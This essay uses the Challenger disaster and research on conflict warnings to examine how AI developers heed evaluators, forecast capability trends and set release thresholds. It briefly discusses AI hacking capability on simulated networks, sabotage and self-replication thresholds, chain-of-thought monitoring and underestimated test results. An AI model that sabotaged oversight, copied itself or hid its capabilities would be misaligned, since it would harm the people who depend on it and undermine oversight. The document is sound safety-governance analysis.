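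On 27 January 1986, with a very cold night forecast at the Florida launch site, Thiokol's engineers calculated that Challenger's O-rings would be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, Thiokol recommended in a teleconference with NASA that the launch wait until the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or above, the lowest temperature of any earlier launch.

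Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, replied that the evidence was inconclusive, because gas had also got past a primary ring at 75°F. He also objected to Thiokol inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold would make things worse.

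Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said this had to be a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend launching, without asking the engineers to vote.

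When Thiokol read out its new recommendation, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. Marshall's managers did not tell the officials in charge of the launch about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

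Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the burden of proof was reversed the night before the Challenger launch. Thiokol had to show at earlier reviews that its boosters were ready to fly, but this time its engineers felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail. Such a reversal can settle the decision when evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of disaster somewhere between 2 and 30 per cent. The shuttle stays on the ground if NASA launches only when engineers can show that the chance is below 1 per cent, but it flies if NASA launches unless they can show that the chance is above 50 per cent. A safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough to use, puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

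### What the temperature data could have shown

Thiokol's charts did not plot ring damage against temperature for every flight, and the discussion concentrated on the seven flights with damage. These had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The pattern appears only when the 16 flights without damage, all launched at 66°F or above, are included. The rings had suffered damage on all four flights launched below 66°F but on only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 250. Statistics teaching material from the University of Waterloo uses the episode to illustrate the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

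In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989) estimated how likely a disaster had been. They applied logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with a variable such as temperature, to the data from those 23 flights, and then estimated how likely damage was to lead to the complete failure of a joint. The estimated probability of a catastrophic failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, the launch temperature they used, and about 2 per cent at 60°F (16°C).

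Waiting for a warmer day would therefore have reduced the probability of disaster by about 11 percentage points. Under the decision rule used for model releases, NASA should have waited unless the delay would do more than 11 per cent as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew. A delay of a few days would have done far less harm than that.

The 13 per cent figure is uncertain, because no shuttle had launched below 53°F and the researchers had to extrapolate well beyond the data. They had three years and knew which part had failed, whereas the engineers had an afternoon to prepare. But the count of colder and warmer flights needed no advanced statistics.

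IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes NASA's resistance to calculating the probability of failures and quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability: "Statistics don't count for anything." Marshall's managers wanted Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, even though NASA had discouraged the methods for producing one. After the accident, a committee used the O-rings to show how NASA could analyse trends and estimate risks, in work published by the National Academies.

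### Gradual acceptance or schedule pressure?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the safety rules, and that the rules had gradually come to permit more damage. She called this process the normalisation of deviance. She had started the work expecting to find that managers had broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

The boosters' design allowed for no damage to the rings. When damage appeared on the second shuttle flight in 1981, engineers studied it, calculated that the ring could have withstood more, and formally accepted the risk. The next flights returned safely, so the engineers came to treat that amount of damage as normal. When worse damage appeared, they went through the same process and accepted it too. Thiokol's own engineers took part, which weakened their position in January 1986, when they objected to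 a problem they had repeatedly called acceptable.

Each safe flight was some evidence that the damage was tolerable, but much weaker evidence than it seemed. Challenger's last launch followed 24 successful ones. Even if every launch had carried a 12 per cent chance of disaster, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of 24 successes in a row.

According to Vaughan, the teleconference also followed normal practice. In NASA's engineering culture, people expected numbers, and Boisjoly had only a judgement based on soot and stiff rubber.

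The Rogers Commission put more weight on pressure. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and wanted to fly 24 a year by 1990. Later in 1986, a US House committee found that this target had contributed directly to unsafe launches.

Vaughan can point out that NASA had already postponed this launch several times, most recently that day because of crosswinds. Managers who cared only about the schedule would not have done that. But the crosswinds exceeded a written limit, and no written limit covered the temperature of the rings. Pressure has the most influence where managers must use their own judgement. On the night before the launch, they wanted firm evidence for waiting but did not ask for equally firm evidence that the rings would seal at 29°F, far colder than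 on any earlier flight. Vaughan explains convincingly why NASA accepted damage to the rings for more than four years, but pressure better explains why managers wanted more evidence for waiting than for launching.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If schedule pressure was the only cause, an independent official with the power to stop a launch might solve the problem. But if people had come to see the damage as normal, that official might see it that way too and allow the launch.

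NASA later lost another shuttle in a similar way. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a risk researcher recalls that in 1988 the head of NASA's mission-safety office and some astronauts were worried about the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles. Foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle on many flights, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam broke the heat shield on Columbia's wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return.

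### How Challenger resembles a model release

Like the Thiokol engineers, evaluators at an AI company may find a problem shortly before a launch that others have planned for months. They often depend on managers to escalate it, and the managers can ask for proof that nobody could produce before the launch. Evaluators may also have accepted a milder form of the problem in an earlier model.

But the defective O-rings kept the same basic design, whereas AI models grow more capable from one to the next. NASA had flown the same design 24 times. An AI developer whose last five models caused no harm has less reason for comfort than NASA had, because the sixth model can do things the earlier ones could not. People also tend to underestimate compounding growth, a problem that did not arise with the O-rings.

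The available responses also differ. NASA could have removed the immediate danger by waiting for warmer weather, but delaying a model's release doesn't make a dangerous capability safer unless the developer uses the time to build safeguards. However, a developer can release a model to a few vetted customers first, and NASA had no similarly limited option for a shuttle launch.

Executives at AI developers may have less motive to take a warning seriously than NASA's managers had before the Challenger launch. When the shuttle broke up, everyone knew at once, and NASA and Thiokol suffered for it. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network, the developer may never find out and may face few consequences.

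### Which warnings of war persuaded policymakers

Challenger is a single case of failed persuasion. Christoph Meyer and his colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful warnings of violent conflict, including in Rwanda, Kosovo, Macedonia, Darfur and Georgia (European Research Council, *How research helps to prevent armed conflicts*, 2012). They studied how the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe received them.

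In King's College London's *More About Foresight*, Meyer reports that the source of a warning mattered most to whether policymakers heeded it. They listened most to senior officials who had recently been in the country concerned and whom they saw as one of their own, with similar political views and some personal connection. Next came journalists who had a record of informed reporting on the region and wrote in newspapers the policymakers respected. Non-governmental organisations such as the International Crisis Group had some influence, but less. A good message increased a warning's effect, but only if the source could get noticed.

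The most persuasive messages concerned a threat to something the recipient valued, compared the situation with a known case, fitted the recipient's view of the world, and were reasonably certain and specific. Many supposed warnings lacked these qualities. *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), the book's concluding chapter, finds that most reports on foreign countries were not presented as warnings, or contained warnings that were heavily hedged or hidden among routine reporting. Some policymakers accused of ignoring a warning may not have recognised it as one.

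Before the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, EU governments received similar warnings but reacted differently. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Explaining Differences in Persuasiveness*, attribute this partly to how threatened each government felt and which policy it already preferred. Governments also considered each source's track record and suspected some sources of national bias.

Even a credible official may have to repeat a warning, try other channels and accept some risk to their career before it is heeded. In 2004, Mukesh Kapila, the senior UN official in Sudan, and Andrew Natsios, who ran the US government's aid agency, warned of mass violence in Darfur. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019) treats this as a successful warning, though the two men's influence varied over time and between organisations. A company will miss many sound warnings if only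 people willing to risk their careers can get them through.

All six governments and organisations had publicly committed to preventing conflict, and the researchers chose them as best cases. Less committed ones might be harder to persuade. A source's influence is also hard to separate from the quality of its evidence, since a senior official just back from the country may know more than anyone else. Relying on trusted people is partly a reasonable response to claims that policymakers cannot check.

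Meyer also found that officials got little credit or money for preventive action. A former US intelligence officer who now leads corporate intelligence at a large company argues in The Cipher Brief that a leader who acts on a false alarm faces visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a sound warning is spread across the institution. He adds that often nobody has the job of turning a warning into a decision. He writes that his company moved people out of danger before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, whereas most governments imposed their toughest sanctions only afterwards. However, this is his own account of his team's success, and moving staff is much easier than agreeing on sanctions.

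### Which warnings should fare best inside a company

If these mechanisms also operate in AI companies, executives should be most likely to heed a warning when it comes from an evaluator they know and trust, includes a result that a sceptic can reproduce, and goes straight to the person who decides. They should also be more likely to heed it before the company has announced a launch date, and when a modest response, such as restricting access, would help.

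Evaluators who warn that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability can often show a successful attack and give a success rate, which Boisjoly could not do for the Challenger shuttle's O-rings. If the company has written down a capability threshold in advance, executives will find it harder to demand at the last minute that staff prove the model is unsafe, or to get used to a series of small increases in capability. Staff also often have less reason to keep quiet, because a high score on a hacking test shows that training worked, and the same skill may help customers secure their software.

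Executives will probably give less weight to a warning about a capability trend than to other warnings. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so an executive who asks for solid data will not get it. The forecast may also be far from what the executive believes, and people discount advice more heavily the further it is from their own opinion.

Organisations will probably heed some warnings about a model's behaviour and pass over others. A test can show that a model goes beyond its instructions, but if the model does this only slightly more often than the last one did, staff may accept the increase, as NASA accepted each increase in O-ring damage.

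Organisations should be least likely to heed warnings about their own processes. An engineer who reports that monitoring is too slow is usually criticising a colleague's work, and often the boss's. Until something goes wrong, the engineer may have no failure to point to, and managers can reply that the system has worked so far.

Commercial interest could change this ranking. The capability that worries evaluators may be the main reason customers want the model, and executives would then have a strong motive to demand more proof of danger. They might resist well-documented evidence that the model can hack more than a complaint about a monitoring gap that an engineer could fix in a week.

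## Can capability trends give warning early enough?

An analyst can turn a capability trend into a warning in five steps: choose a measure of the skill, fit a growth rate to past models, name the level at which the skill becomes dangerous, work out when models will reach it, and compare that date with the time that safeguards need. Suppose the skill doubles every D months, the dangerous level is k times today's, and the safeguards take S months to build. Then

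lead time = D × log₂ k − S,

where log₂ k is the number of doublings in a k-fold increase. If the result is negative, the developer should already have started.

### A worked example with hacking skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI models self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. At an 80 per cent success rate, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

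In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If the dangerous level is four times today's, models would reach it in 16 months at the earlier rate and in about 9 months at the later one. Safeguards that take 12 months, if started today, would be ready in time only at the earlier rate.

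| AISI's estimate | Doubling time | Time to reach the dangerous level | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 2.6 months too late |

The safeguards will be ready in time only if AI's offensive cyber capabilities take at least six months to double. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, separately tested models with ten security professionals and found that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that rate, the safeguards would be about half a month late.

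A developer that relied on the first estimate in November 2025 could have waited until March 2026 to start work, and would have finished in March 2027. If the skill was really doubling every 4.7 months, models would have reached the dangerous level in August 2026.

The warning time depends more on which capability level is dangerous than on the exact growth rate. When AISI left out any single model, its estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which puts two doublings at 8.2 to 10 months. But if the dangerous level is eight times today's rather than four, the time to reach it rises from 9.4 to 14.1 months, and the safeguards are ready with two months to spare. Nobody has established which time horizon makes a model dangerous. AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs, and AISI cautions that its trend does not predict when models will reach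 any particular threshold.

A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide when to start. If the work takes 12 months and the doubling time is 4.7 months, it has to begin when models are at about a sixth of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of 8 months, it can wait until they are at a little over a third. A capability threshold in a safety framework therefore gives no lead time if it is set at the dangerous level and work starts only when models reach it.

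Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Even an isolated jump that doubles the best models' horizon leaves only one doubling before the dangerous level and gives the developer 4.7 months less time.

The success rate also matters, because a horizon measured at 80 per cent will give warning too late if an attacker can easily retry. Such an attacker doesn't need a model that works that often. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 per cent. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert defenders, which AISI's simulated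 network didn't have.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a similar measure for software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks, then related each model's success rate to how long those people took.

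This works only if a model fails some of the tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are almost four doublings apart, which is about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. That is longer than the safeguards in the worked example would take to build.

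AISI has the same difficulty. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI still gets usable figures because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Keeping the limit fixed lets AISI compare models over time, but the resulting figures understate what models can do now, so an analyst who relies on them may think the dangerous level is further away than it is.

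One remedy is to write longer tasks, but this is slow and expensive because someone has to find out how long people take to complete them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. If those estimates were too high, so were the time horizons of the models that completed the tasks.

METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that would take people far longer. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

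The update also included work that a computer cannot mark automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's ratings still rose, from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. But a few grades a year apart are too little data to estimate a growth rate, so analysts cannot yet calculate a lead time for this kind of skill.

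Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks taking 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An analyst who fitted a growth rate to the easier increase would have overestimated how quickly models would achieve the next one.

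*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this objection, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. If so, progress that looks exponential may reflect the scale more than the models. The objection is weaker if the analyst defines the dangerous level as a specific task, such as completing a particular simulated attack. The analyst then has to predict when models will complete that task, and the size of each step matters less.

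The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This postpones the problem of running out of hard tasks, because harder tests can still separate models that have mastered the easier ones. The score can show that overall progress has sped up, but it is less useful for defining a dangerous level, because two models with the same score may differ widely in hacking skill. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train models on such tasks. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

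### Trends inside the companies

Published trends are mostly based on released models, so they can lag behind the models developers already have. In 2026 Anthropic let METR researchers spend 11 weeks examining its internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very unsure of that number.

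If growth is speeding up, an analyst who assumes steady growth will overestimate how much time decision-makers have. Progress that would have taken 12 months at the old pace would take 4 to 9 months at the new one.

Outsiders cannot check the finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR also acknowledged that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

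The cause is also in dispute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Both could be partly right, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without enlarging its training runs any faster.

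Naam mainly argues that tests greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models complete research tasks that their own staff assign. Naam estimates that the models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An estimate based on Epoch's index and METR's time horizons is 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap may arise because METR measures tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist may work up to ten times faster.

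If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, performance on real work would trail test performance by about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. Naam believes the gap is widening, which would give decision-makers more time. But performance on real tasks is improving. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. These figures cover research at an AI company, so they are weak evidence about hacking, where success is easier to check.

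### Pachocki's proposal

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a measure that does not depend on a list of tasks. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. To see how well it has learned, developers give it text that they kept out of the training data and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all N tokens:

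log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Pachocki reports scores on text from OpenAI's internal codebase. In the table, the typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens, which equals e raised to the power of minus the score.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
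|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown new capabilities |

By the time developers first use models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, he wants them to have agreed on how to evaluate these models and challenge their safety cases. He also proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

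A developer can measure perplexity while a model is still in training, well before anyone knows what the model can do. A limit on perplexity could therefore take effect before a dangerous skill appears. But Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which capabilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear next. Staff who are warned only that some unknown capability is coming have a reason to test more widely and tighten security, but little help in choosing specific safeguards.

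He concedes that the measure misses advances made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious gap. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, shows that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, by Lee's figures, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, which is more than six doublings. Someone watching only perplexity would have had no warning of one of the largest increases in capability so far. Developers held to a limit on perplexity alone could also keep improving their models by other means, so the proposal would have to rely heavily on its "other measurements".

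Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because developers use different training data and test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total −ln p of 900. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, they score 0.90 and 1.00 per token. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring per byte of text instead. Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, divided into tokens the same way, and reported a score of 0.819. Such a comparison is possible only if OpenAI shares its test text. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's own curve may be partly an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts this.

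Nobody knows the lowest error score a model could reach, because some of any text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the error that a model could still eliminate if that minimum is 0.60, but only 17 per cent if it is 0.30. Analysts therefore cannot simply extend the curve to predict when models will reach a given score, and equal falls in the score may correspond to very different gains in ability.

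Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It can even rank the less accurate of two models higher, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models each choose between two options ten times. The first gives the right option a probability of 60 per cent nine times and 40 per cent once, while the second gives it 90 per cent eight times and 30 per cent twice. The first is right more often, but the second has the lower, and therefore better, log-perplexity (0.33 against 0.55) because it is more confident when it is right. This matters less when OpenAI compares its own successive models, where better prediction has generally accompanied greater ability.

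### Misjudging exponential growth

Even a good measurement of a capability is little use if the person who receives it misjudges how fast that capability will grow. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extrapolate exponential growth from numbers and graphs, and found that they greatly underestimated it. The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, reaches about 22,000 five steps later.

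The error also affects what people are willing to do. In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans tended to perceive the exponential growth of COVID-19 as linear. Telling people how to avoid the mistake raised their estimates of the virus's growth and their support for social distancing.

An executive could make the same mistake about a model. Suppose the time horizon for hacking rose from 4 to 8 hours over the past 4.7 months, and 32 hours is dangerous. An executive who expects another 4 hours every 4.7 months will think there are 28 months left, but if the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, it will reach 32 hours in 9.4 months. Analysts can reduce this risk by reporting when they expect the horizon to reach 32 hours along with the growth rate, so the executive doesn't have to extrapolate.

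### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

Experts who know about exponential growth have also underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction, gave it 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how well models would do on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

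METR's own staff have made similar errors. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance of it being below about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she recounts that Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours about a month later. By November, METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, close to the top of her range, though METR had changed its tasks by then. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the METR team that went into Anthropic had not expected to find substantial acceleration either.

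Other forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred, at least on real work. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this overestimates the length of real tasks AI can complete at AI companies by a factor of more than 100, though he acknowledges that *AI 2027* allowed for a gap between tests and real work. But thezvi points out that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic several months earlier than the scenario had predicted. People who assess a forecaster's record therefore need to compare each prediction with results on the same measure.

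METR's findings at Anthropic led several forecasters to expect dramatic change much sooner. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. The magazine calls this view an outlier. Because Christiano gave no number, nobody will be able to score his forecast properly.

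An executive can act on a trend without knowing which forecaster is right. In the worked example, suppose the doubling time is either 8 months or 4.7, and the executive can start work on the safeguards now or in four months. If growth is slow, the safeguards will be ready in time either way. If it is fast, they will be 2.6 months late if work starts now and 6.6 months late if it starts in four months. Suppose each month without safeguards causes a loss of 5 units, and starting now causes an extra loss of 2 because it takes engineers off other work. Starting now then avoids a loss of 20 if growth is fast, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of fast growth is above 10 per cent.

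## How do AI developers turn test results into release decisions?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such policies, found that they set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate. The frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in which capabilities have a threshold and in who can stop a launch.

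### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" threshold in one of these areas if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "critical" threshold if it could open unprecedented ones. A model at the high threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the critical threshold also needs them during development (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025).

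If evaluators at OpenAI find that a new model can break into well-defended networks, they report this to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff that judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A safety committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. At launch, OpenAI publishes a system card, which summarises the tests and safeguards.

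Evaluators do not have to prove that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking skills in its Astra model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, based on expert opinion and a few days of test results.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements, but does not promise that the group will review each one.

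### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and skill to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and the fourth, AI that automates research.

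None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is about hacking, so a model that could break into well-defended networks would not cross any of them because of that ability alone. Anthropic may still act on the result. It notes on its policy updates page that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some internal ones. Staff experts draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and deployment. The board usually learns of a decision after it is made, when the executives send over the decision, the report and the internal criticism. They send the same material to the Long-Term Benefit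 Trust, an outside body set up to protect the company's public mission.

As an exception, both the board and the trust must approve the report when a decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. The second check is sensible because executives can use this argument to justify almost any launch in a crowded market.

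The policy also addresses some reasons employees keep quiet. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and other staff with ordinary clearance see a version with few redactions. But until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the full Risk Report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. Any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report that concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer.

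### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches one of those levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes the rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must approve the plan, "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or the Trust & Compliance Council. That wording doesn't specify which council decides in a given case, so an outsider cannot tell who would be responsible for a bad decision.

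| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a threshold for hacking? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts who draft the Risk Report | Staff who write the response plan |
| Who decides | Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more internal councils |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board or the trust, if the case depends on marginal risk | Not specified |
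| What the board sees | Its safety committee oversees decisions | The decision, the report and internal criticism | Not specified |
| What the company publishes | System cards | Risk Reports and system cards | Model cards |

### The case for setting thresholds in advance

When executives agree on a threshold early, they decide what a test result means before they know which launch it will delay. Suppose they agree in January that a model needs extra safeguards if it completes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In June, two weeks before its launch, a model reaches that threshold. Without the agreement, someone would probably argue that three successes are too few to matter, and nobody could tell whether that person would have thought so in January.

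An evaluator's bias towards caution also matters less when there is a threshold, because the evaluator reports a score that others can check and the executives have already decided how to respond to it. The engineers who objected to Challenger's launch had no such threshold to cite.

However, a threshold written years ahead may measure the wrong thing. In 2023 Anthropic made stronger safeguards depend partly on whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help. A year later it decided that the level of this skill it had chosen did not justify those safeguards, and that a model reaching it should instead undergo further tests. It also stopped naming the tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early.

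Anthropic gave up a numerical safety margin at the same time. Its first policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. A model that passed its tests was supposed to be at least six times below the dangerous level, so if Anthropic tested again after a fourfold increase, the new model would still be below that level by a factor of 1.5. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not give confident predictions of this kind. Version 2 of the policy required only informal estimates.

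A threshold also works only if the tests measure the model's capabilities accurately. In the same review, Anthropic found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model tested without them can score below a threshold that users would easily get it to reach. Anthropic judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low.

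Under OpenAI's framework, an executive who cannot dispute that a model has reached a capability threshold can still call weak safeguards sufficient. The framework requires safeguards for a high-capability model to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch objected that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how sure the company must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

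### OpenAI's clause on rivals

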